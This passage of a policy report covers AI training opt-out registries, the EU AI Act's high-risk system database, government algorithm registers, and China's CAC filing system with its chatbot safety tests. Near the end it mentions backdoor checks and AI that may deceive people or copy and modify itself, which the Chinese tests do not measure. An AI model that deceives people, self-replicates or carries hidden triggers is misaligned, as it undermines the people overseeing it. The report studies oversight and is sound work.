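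Stability did not publish the list of images it used for the new version, so artists could not verify its claim that it had left theirs out. Three years later, the registry was still one of several competing tools. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, included it in a reply to the Commission about tools its members had used. Bitkom's *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* concludes that none of the seven solutions it examined has achieved significant market adoption.

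Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has archived the web for 18 years. It adds several billion pages a month and makes the archive free to use, so it is a common source of training data. Publishers that object have sent it legal demands. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing every demand it receives in a list, explaining that many users of the archive did not know about them.

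The list helps a developer that wants to respect publishers' wishes, and makes it harder for any developer to claim it didn't know them. But Common Crawl does not require users to check the list before downloading, and anyone who downloaded an earlier archive already has the pages. The list also covers only publishers that sent a legal demand. Common Crawl advises the others to use robots.txt.

### The Commission's plan for a European registry

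In July 2026 the European Commission published a year-long study of whether the EU should have its own registry of opt-outs. The researchers interviewed and surveyed rightsholders and developers and held a workshop. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, they found existing opt-out methods "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, and said developers face contradictory signals. They concluded that a registry was feasible and could be useful alongside the other methods.

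Spawning's registry had used addresses, but the study favours the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a content fingerprint that became an international standard in 2024. A publisher has to obtain an ISBN for a book from an agency, whereas anyone who has a file can compute its ISCC with free software. The code has several parts:

- The meta-code comes from descriptive information such as the title, if there is any.
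- The semantic-code reflects what the work is about, so that works with similar meanings get similar codes.
- The content-code comes from the text, image or sound itself.
- The data-code comes from the raw bytes of the file.
- The instance-code is an ordinary hash, which matches only an identical file.

Software recognises copies mainly by comparing their content-codes. To make the code for a picture, it shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels and calculates how strongly various broad patterns of light and dark appear in it. It keeps 64 of these values and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the others. Compressing the file or changing its format hardly affects the broad patterns, so most of the 64 digits stay the same. To compare two pictures, a program counts the digits that differ.

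Someone then has to decide how many digits can differ between two codes that still count as a match. Suppose a registry holds 80 million pictures and a developer checks 5 billion against it, which makes 4 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If unrelated pictures had random codes, the chance that all 64 digits agree would be 1 in 2⁶⁴, and the developer should expect no false matches. But requiring all the digits to agree would miss many slightly altered copies. If the developer accepts up to eight differing digits, the chance of a match rises to about 1 in 3.6 billion, and the expected number of false matches is about 110 million.

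A code of 128 digits with the same proportional tolerance would bring the expected number below one. But real pictures are not random, and two photographs of a sunset over the sea have much in common, so only testing can establish the true error rates. Fingerprints can also miss excerpts, because the code for a whole novel will not match a web page that quotes one chapter.

Wolters Kluwer describes how rightsholders and developers would use the registry. To opt out, a rightsholder would:

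1. Compute the work's ISCC, which can happen in a web browser without uploading the file.
2. Create a record in the registry, either through a form or in bulk through software.
3. State the refusal in that record.

The developer would obtain a work, compute its ISCC in the same way and check the registry for a refusal. These steps can all run automatically. Unlike DROP's hashed telephone numbers, codes computed from published works reveal very little.

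A developer cannot compute a work's ISCC until it has copied the work, which is what the rightsholder wanted to prevent. This is a good reason for the second check the study describes, in which developers would look up refused websites before crawling them. That check would work much like robots.txt and would not use the ISCC.

### Who would run it

The study recommends a pilot before any wider launch. The pilot would test a central search tool connected to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). Rightsholders could register with an organisation that knows their field, and developers could search the registrations in one place. EUIPO made a similar proposal in May 2026 for copyright databases in general.

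CommonsDB, a Commission-funded pilot, is a small precedent. It spent 18 months building a registry of public domain and openly licensed works, identified by ISCC, and aimed to cover five million works. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) report more than 6.6 million verified declarations and conclude that registries of this kind work at scale. According to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, each declaration is timestamped and signed by its maker with a key tied to a web domain.

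CommonsDB shows that the technology can hold millions of records. It is weaker evidence for opt-out registries, because it lists works that people may use freely. Developers lose nothing by consulting it, but they would have to give up data to comply with a registry of refusals.

Keller and Posth say that the study left open how to govern the system. They propose many independent registries that share records through a common protocol, with EUIPO setting standards, certifying the registries and running the combined search. Both have a stake in the outcome, since Keller's organisation, Open Future, led CommonsDB and Posth's company, Liccium, helped to build it. Their argument that organisations close to a field can best check its records is still plausible, because a photographers' society is more likely than an EU office to notice that someone has claimed another photographer's pictures.

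Such false claims could be a serious problem because the proposed registry would not decide who owns a work. A prankster could opt out the complete works of Shakespeare, or a company could register material its competitors rely on. A signature would show who made the claim, and the study includes a procedure for disputes, but a careful developer would probably leave out the disputed work until the dispute was resolved.

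### Objections from publishers and technology companies

Publishers doubt that better signals would change what developers do. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, by the scientific publishers' association STM, says the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not resolve concerns about compliance. The feasibility study gives only indicative cost scenarios. Kim and colleagues' results give some support to the objection about compliance, since many bots ignored a signal that has been free to read for three decades.

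The technology industry objects to the number of signals. Project DisCo argues that only robots.txt is mature and robust enough, and that more mechanisms would raise the cost of innovation in the EU. But robots.txt can't help photographers whose pictures are on someone else's site. A central search tool might answer part of the industry's complaint by giving developers one place to look, but the registry would supplement the existing methods, so developers would still have to read robots.txt.

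*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system as a compromise between unrestricted mining and a duty to license every work. Biga wants opt-outs to be standardized and machine-readable so that rightsholders and AI developers know when one is valid. He also argues that copyright still protects authors when a model's output copies their work, so the training stage may not be the best place to defend them. Protection against copied output offers little to an illustrator who fears losing customers to a model that doesn't reproduce any of her drawings.

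Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), by contrast, supports an EU registry. The organisation, which writes licences for people who want to share their work, complains that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt and that users struggle to determine a work's copyright status.

The burden on individuals was one of the objections that stopped a similar plan in the United Kingdom. In December 2024 the British government proposed to allow AI training unless rightsholders opted out, and it considered a "do not train" registry as one way to do so. Respondents objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out every copy of their work on every platform. The government has since shelved the proposal and is gathering more evidence, Pinsent Masons reports. Fingerprints would make multiple copies easier to handle, but authors would still have to know that the registry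 exists and enter each work.

The Commission has not committed to building the registry. It will consider possible next steps in light of the study and EUIPO's work, according to *European Commission*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office.

### Agreeing on a standard

Developers could comply more easily if everyone expressed refusals in the same way. The IETF, which made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022, set up a working group in 2025 to agree on common terms for preferences about AI. A site could then permit search and refuse training without listing bots by name, though even an agreed standard would only express a preference. The group planned to finish by August 2025 but missed that date, and in October 2026 Creative Commons found that there was still no agreed standard. Cloudflare has introduced its own line for robots.txt, called Content-Signal, which covers search, AI answers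 and training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of their 569 sites.

The Commission is separately drawing up a list of protocols that model providers should recognise. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights from text and data* explains that, to qualify, a protocol must be state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders in different creative fields. The Commission took submissions until 23 January 2026, according to CMS, and held a workshop on 2 June, which CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) describes.

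Tools other than robots.txt may struggle to meet the last condition. Rightsholders have little reason to adopt a protocol that developers ignore, and developers have little reason to support one that few rightsholders use. A place on the list could break this deadlock, but Bitkom found no significant adoption of any of the tools it examined. If the Commission applies the condition strictly, the newer tools cannot get the official recognition that might lead people to adopt them.

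### Models that have already used a work

A refusal comes too late for a model that has finished training. During training, a program gives the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicts it, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model to improve the prediction. It then adjusts the same numbers again for the next passage. The finished model therefore has no separate part for each book that an engineer could delete.

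Once a model has been trained on a book, the only certain way to remove the book's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Engineers can adjust the model to remove that influence, but confirming that none remains is hard. They can also filter the model's output to stop it from reproducing the text. If the developer has released the model for download, people will continue to use the old version whatever the developer does.

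Opt-outs affect only models trained afterward. Even then, a developer that checks for opt-outs only when collecting a work, then trains on it a year later, will miss any made in between. The rules for an AI registry could require developers to check again shortly before each training run, much as telemarketers must regularly recheck the Do Not Call Registry.

An author who suspects that a developer ignored a refusal also has trouble proving it, because developers rarely publish their training data. The AI Act requires a public summary, but under the Commission's template developers list the most heavily used web domains, not individual works. A website's logs may record a visit from a bot using a company's name, but the name could be false, and a visit does not prove that the company trained on the page. If the developer got the work from Common Crawl or another site, the author's logs will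 have no record of it.

A model that reproduces long passages of a book gives much better evidence that it was trained on that book, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly texts that appear many times. Researchers have also devised statistical tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. On large language models, these tests are often little better than guessing, and a famous book's text could have reached the model through quotations and reviews.

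A registry with reliable dates would at least establish when the author refused to allow training. If developers had to query a central operator, its records could also show whether a company had checked a particular work, but the queries would reveal what the company was collecting. To prove a breach, the author would still need evidence that the developer copied the work after the refusal, and most of that evidence is on the developer's computers.

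## The EU database of high-risk AI systems and public-sector algorithm registers

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to register certain AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, in a public database before selling them. The European Commission has not yet opened the database but is expected to in the second half of 2027. Several governments already publish registries of the algorithms they use, but auditors have found large gaps in these registries.

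Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is a "provider", and an organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to public benefits. Only Annex III systems go into the database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a test version of the site.

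### Who registers, and what the public can see

The amended law, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 49* and the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, asks for different information from different registrants:

| Who registers | What the entry contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | 13 items, including its purpose, the data it uses, an outline of how it works and the countries where it is available | Everyone |
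| Provider that judges its own Annex III system not to be high-risk | 7 items, including its purpose and the exemption claimed | Everyone |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | 5 items, including a link to the provider's entry and summaries of impact assessments | Everyone |
| Any of these, for policing, migration or border control | A shortened version | The Commission and certain national authorities |
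| Anyone registering a high-risk system for critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply | Left to each country | Left to each country |

Providers must register before they put a system on the market or into service, and public bodies must register before they use one. Private companies that use high-risk systems do not have to register, but they may do so voluntarily, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

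The hidden entries have fewer readers and contain less information. A company that sells a high-risk system to the police does not have to describe the system's data or logic in its entry, and a police force leaves out the summaries of its impact assessments. If a provider decides that its policing system is not high-risk, the entry omits the exemption the provider relies on, so officials who want to know the reason have to ask for it.

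The Commission operates the database, but registrants enter their own information. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Neither article requires an official to approve an entry before the system goes on sale, so registration is not a licence. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of its entries, but Article 71 does not require the Commission to do the same. Outsiders may therefore have to save their own copies to check whether a provider has rewritten its system's stated purpose.

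### Registering a hiring tool

Suppose a company in Lisbon develops a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for a job. Recruitment is one of the purposes in Annex III, so the company first has to decide whether an exemption applies. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
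- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict how well they will do a job. The ranking program does this, so it is high-risk even if the company argues that ranking is only preparation for a recruiter's decision. A simpler program that only converts CVs into a standard layout could probably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

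The company then checks that its program meets the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. It can do this assessment itself for a hiring tool, but systems that use biometrics may also need a certificate from an outside assessor. The company opens an account in the database and proves its identity with documents that vary between countries. It then describes the program's purpose, inputs and logic in an online form and uploads the declaration and the instructions for use. On the Commission's test site, each entry has a number such as HRAIS-182947 and a status such as "On Market" or "Recalled", which the provider must keep up to date.

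Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain both buy the program. The council has to register as a deployer, link to the company's entry, and summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one is required, on data protection. The supermarket does not have to register. An applicant the supermarket rejects can read about the program in the database, but cannot find out there that the supermarket used it. Applicants have to rely on the employer to tell them, which other parts of the Act require when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

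### Fines and the duty to check

Providers that fail to register high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit. The Lisbon company, with a turnover of €20 million, would risk a fine of up to €600,000, while a multinational with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million.

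The fine is less certain for a provider that claims an exemption. Article 99(4), which sets these amounts, covers breaches of the duties listed in Article 16, which include registration only for high-risk systems. Member states must set their own penalties for other breaches. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, partly closes this gap by letting the Commission's AI Office impose the larger fines for breaches of any applicable provision, but only on operators it supervises. These are mainly companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, and the largest online platforms and search engines.

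Public bodies also help enforce registration. Under Article 26(8), a public body must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the database, and must inform the provider or distributor. A provider that wants to sell to councils, schools and hospitals therefore has a commercial reason to register. The Act places no similar duty on private buyers, so a company that sells its hiring tool only to supermarkets would lose no customers by not registering, and a regulator would have to discover the omission.

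### Providers that judge their own systems

The Act originally required providers to register Annex III systems even when they had decided that the systems were not high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty and presented the change as a way of "reducing the registration burden" for systems that perform low-risk tasks in sensitive areas. In the Commission's view, a company whose software only reformats CVs should not have to register it publicly. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

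But an authority can only ask for a document if it knows the system exists. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that the proposal would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption too readily. A provider that wrongly decided its system was low-risk would have avoided both the safety requirements and the database entry that might have exposed the mistake.

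Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the duty to register but reduced it. *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, by the law firm Travers Smith, describes this as a reversal of earlier drafts. The recital explaining the compromise calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

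Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original form, which had nine items. The legislators removed two of them, the list of countries where the system is available and a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk. An entry will now show which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not the argument for it.

Omitting the summary saves providers little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway, and it makes the public entry much less useful. If the Lisbon company wrongly registered its ranking program as a "preparatory task", a researcher could compare that claim with the program's stated purpose, but would not have the summary, which might have revealed that recruiters only look at the first 20 names. Regulators can still use the shorter entries to decide which systems to investigate. They could start with products that are registered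 as exempt but advertised as choosing the best candidates.

### The delay and the unclear starting date

Most duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, so the amending regulation moved the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

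The database is also delayed. Henning (2026) reported in July that the Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, originally written for the news site Euractiv. If it opens near the end of that period, providers will have little or no time to register before the main duties begin.

Some compliance guides state that a registration portal opened in February 2026, but they may have mistaken the test site for it. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes itself as "the official database", but it is labelled "POC", which usually stands for proof of concept. In August 2026 its contents also looked like test data. The 23 systems in the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* include one whose provider is called "High Risk Test CY" and whose input is listed as "TESTING DATA".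 The 22 uses in the European Commission's *Deployments* include a system called AI_BIAS, whose user is named "six-seven".

It is also unclear whether the duty to register has already begun. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. Read literally, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* gives that date. Henning notes that the wording could mean companies had to register by then.

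There is a good argument for the later date. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which defines them, is in Section 1 and does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act gives December 2027 for the obligations on these systems, without treating registration separately. Articles 16 and 26, which connect registration to the EU-level fine and require public bodies to check the database, are in Section 3 and also start in December 2027. A company also cannot register in a database that has not opened, and a regulator would struggle to justify punishing it for failing to register.

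### Systems already in use

High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's bans, such as those on certain kinds of social scoring, apply regardless of when a system was launched.

The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. According to the recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. If the Lisbon company sold its program to one supermarket in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged program to a hundred more in 2028 without registering it. A competitor launching a nearly identical program in January 2028 would have to register before its first sale.

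Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* expect companies to take advantage of this exemption. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that companies have an incentive to launch the riskiest systems before the deadline, because those have the most obligations. Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, said companies might rush products out to avoid the cost of complying. Legislators made the exemption to give providers enough time and to clarify which rules apply to existing products.

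How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a provider that replaces the AI model inside its hiring tool may struggle to argue that the design is the same. But the provider makes that judgement first, and regulators have no public record of an unregistered system's earlier design for comparison. For its first few years, the database will probably cover new systems better than those that already affect most people.

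### What governments have disclosed about their own algorithms

The part of the EU database that covers public bodies resembles registries that several governments already keep. In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened what they described as the first city registries of AI, developed with the Finnish company Saidot. Entries described in plain language what data a system used, how staff supervised it and what risks it posed, and the cities invited residents to comment. Both cities began with a handful of systems, such as Helsinki's chatbots and an Amsterdam program that helped find illegal holiday rentals.

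The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two registries as a model for others. Cath and Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that a small, selective list could become "ethics theater". They argued that such a registry makes a city's use of AI look normal and well managed without addressing whether the city should use a system at all. Because the cities chose which systems to list, residents could not assume that an unlisted system was not in use.

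The Dutch national government opened its own registry in December 2022, following a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. One tool it used to select families for checks had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Registration was voluntary at first. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the registry, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

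Even 5% may overstate the registry's coverage, since the organisations supplied the list of systems and could have forgotten some. The registry also accepts simple algorithms that are not AI, so nobody could have worked out from the total number of entries how many AI systems were missing.

Britain made its registry compulsory for central government in February 2024. Departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The requirement is government policy, not law, and departments are not fined for ignoring it. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the change and that the registry held nine records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

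The exact number of missing British records is unknown. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, 37%, or about 32, said they already used AI. Some of their tools, such as those for internal office work, would not have needed a record. Still, 33 records more than a year later is low, given that a single tax or benefits department may use several AI tools.

The United States has the largest of these registries. A presidential order of December 2020 required most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, with exceptions for the military and intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies in 2023. The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five agencies had provided complete information. By December 2024 the combined inventory listed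 more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

The American inventory has a practical consequence that the British and Dutch registries lack. Under rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, agencies must test and monitor their "high-impact" uses of AI, and stop any that do not meet the minimum standards unless a senior official grants a waiver. Agencies themselves decide which uses are high-impact, so they have the same incentive as a European provider to understate a system's importance.

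None of these audits measured who reads the entries. Britain divides each record into a short summary for the public and a longer section for specialists, on the assumption that few people will want the technical details. Journalists and auditors have so far made the most visible use of the registries, often by pointing out what was missing. A job applicant will be able to search the EU database by keyword, but this will help little unless the employer names the program that ranked the applications.

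## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China already operates the kind of registry that the EU has legislated for but not yet opened. A company that offers an influential algorithm or a generative AI service to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator. When the registry began in 2022, companies filled in a form after launch. For chatbots, filing has since become a condition of launch. The company must pass tests, and app stores must check the result.

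### Three sets of rules

The first rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they apply to software that ranks, filters, recommends or generates content, or that assigns jobs to workers. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, and the rules define neither phrase. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app with a link to the entry.

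The filing website opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), and the CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, but contained very little information. For example, the microblogging site Weibo explained that its list of trending searches adds search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022) point out in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could have guessed this.

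Sheehan and Du learned more from the instruction manual for companies, whose screenshots show parts of the form that the public never sees. A company must name each dataset it used to train the algorithm and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the registry gave the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, though some observers had thought it did.

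Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, voices, faces or video, took effect on 10 January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as published in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, require both the companies that supply the technology and those that run the service to file.

The measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 procedure. It sets no deadline of its own, so on a literal reading a company could launch a chatbot first and file within ten working days, but officials have not applied it that way. Baidu tested its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with invited users for more than five months and opened it to everyone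 on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

| Rules | Who files | What the regulator receives | What the public sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Providers of services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Type and use of the algorithm, training datasets, self-assessment | A short general description and a filing number | Within ten working days after launch |
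| Deep synthesis (2023) | The same providers, and their technology suppliers | The same filing, plus a security assessment for new functions | The same | The same deadline for the filing |
| Generative AI (2023) | Providers of such services to the mainland public | The algorithm filing, plus a safety report with test results | Little more than the names of the service and company, and a number | In practice, before launch |

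### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, treats the algorithm filing and the model filing as separate procedures. A company that has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot needs both. For the algorithm filing, it submits a letter of commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment and the text for publication.

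The model filing takes much more work. A committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards set out the tests in February 2024 (translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, 2024). The company first checks its training data, and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and 96% of them must be clean. Software also inspects at least a tenth of the collection, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

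Next, the company tests the chatbot with three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions try to draw out prohibited content. The company samples 1,000 of them, and at least 900 answers must be free of every listed risk. It repeats this check with human reviewers, a keyword search and a classification program.
- At least 500 questions are ones that the chatbot should refuse. Out of 300 sampled, it must refuse at least 285.
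- At least 500 are ones that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Out of 300 sampled, it may refuse no more than 15, so a chatbot that refuses everything close to politics will fail.

The 90% threshold in the first test is lenient. A chatbot that gives a prohibited answer to 8% of the questions would pass a single check about 99% of the time. The company also writes the questions itself or hires someone to do it, and has a reason to keep them easy. As a safeguard, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality must sign the report. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the CAC's local offices also test the models directly with batches of questions.

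The company submits its documents to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. If the national office accepts the filing, it publishes a filing number on its website. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

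Once the model has launched, the company must retest it after each important update, keep a list of at least 10,000 prohibited keywords, and revise that list every week. It must also take measures, such as suspending service, against a user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 90% threshold and adds regular checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory, though the standard's introduction says it supports the management of filings. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translators for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures amid "cutthroat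 competition and rapid model iteration". Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all develop AI models, helped to draft the standard.

### Registration for products built on a filed model

Many companies use another developer's model instead of training their own. A travel agency, for example, might build an assistant that sends each customer's question to an Alibaba model and displays the reply. If Alibaba has completed a full filing for the model, the agency only has to register its product with the local internet office, without a national review.

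This arrangement lets officials examine one model closely and spend less time on the products that depend on it. It also gives model developers a commercial reason to file. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds a service on someone else's model must use a model that its developer has filed, so an unfiled model is of little use to Chinese businesses that serve the public. However, a model that passed its tests as a general chatbot could still give poor advice when another company turns it into a medical assistant.

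Since July 2026 new registrations have outnumbered new filings. There were 133 registrations and 124 filings in July and August, as the business news outlet Yicai reported in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October. Together with the year-end figures in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), it gives the following totals:

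| Date | Services with a full filing | Products with a registration |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Beijing accounted for about 30% of the filed models at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The filing counts are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

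The registry's coverage is also unclear, because nobody has published an independent count of the generative AI services open to the Chinese public. The 2023 measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank's internal assistant or a laboratory's most advanced unreleased model can lawfully stay off the list.

The registry also may not keep up with changes to the models. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet the CAC's notice records only one changed filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list and developers were updating their models often. Some companies may have filed a new version as a new service, and others may have decided that an update did not alter anything they had filed. In either case, users can tell from a filing number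 which service passed the review, but not whether they are using the version that passed.

### App stores and penalties

The fines for failing to file are small. A provider that does not file a recommendation algorithm first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and a temporary ban on updating its content. Officials can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false documents. The generative AI measures refer to the penalties in other laws and, where those laws set none, allow officials to suspend the service.

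Losing access to customers matters more to a company than a fine of this size. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check whether a service has completed its security assessment and filing, and to act if it has not, for example by refusing to list the app or by removing it. App stores are well placed to do this because they already review each app before listing it, and there are far fewer stores than apps. The CAC also requires products to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, which the store can look up. A dishonest developer could copy another company's number, so the store also needs to check that the names match.

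On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. Press reports identified the operator as Apple. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, quote the store's explanation. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, cited the deep synthesis rules and mentioned a permit from the industry ministry. The case shows that a store will remove apps in bulk on regulatory grounds. It is weaker evidence that stores check filings one by one, because the permit mentioned was not the CAC filing.

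In April 2025 the CAC also acted directly, beginning a national campaign against misuse of AI whose targets included services that had skipped filing or registration. By June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and the mini-programs that run inside larger apps. It did not say how many were unfiled, and the campaign also covered other offences, such as tools for undressing people in photographs. Even so, the figure was several times the number of services then on the list, which suggests that many small products had reached the public without appearing there.

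### What the review tests

The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in services such as medicine. Regulators elsewhere would recognise many of these risks, but few democracies would require a company to prove that its chatbot avoids harming the country's image.

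Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, concluded in a 2024 review that the registry served mainly to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Sheehan and Du observe that the government alone decides what counts as a security risk, and that citizens have no part in evaluating bias. Because the detailed filings are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials examine fraud and privacy as closely as dissent.

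The tests also barely cover the most dangerous things an advanced model might do. The document tells companies to pay attention to AI that may deceive people or copy and modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. None of these has its own category among the 31 risks or its own pass mark, so a chatbot could meet every numerical threshold without anyone measuring how much it would help someone make a weapon.

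It is also uncertain how well officials can understand the filings. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC staff. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was useful as a starting point, because even a basic outline would show officials which questions to ask next. Later events support this view, since within two years of the first filings China had moved from short descriptions submitted after launch to numerical tests before launch.

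Analysts disagree about how much the system burdens companies. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a debate over whether regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". The growth in filings and Beijing's individual guidance fit the "helping hand" description better, at least for companies in favoured cities. But the average wait of two months is long for a start-up whose competitors release a new model every few weeks. The published figures also count only successful filings, so they don't show how many companies withdrew, failed or never applied.

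China's experience is good evidence that a government can run a registry of this size, and that companies will accept a demanding procedure when they can't reach the public without it. But the CAC had advantages that other regulators may lack. It already controlled which foreign websites people could visit and had long supervised what domestic platforms published.

### Open-weight models and foreign services

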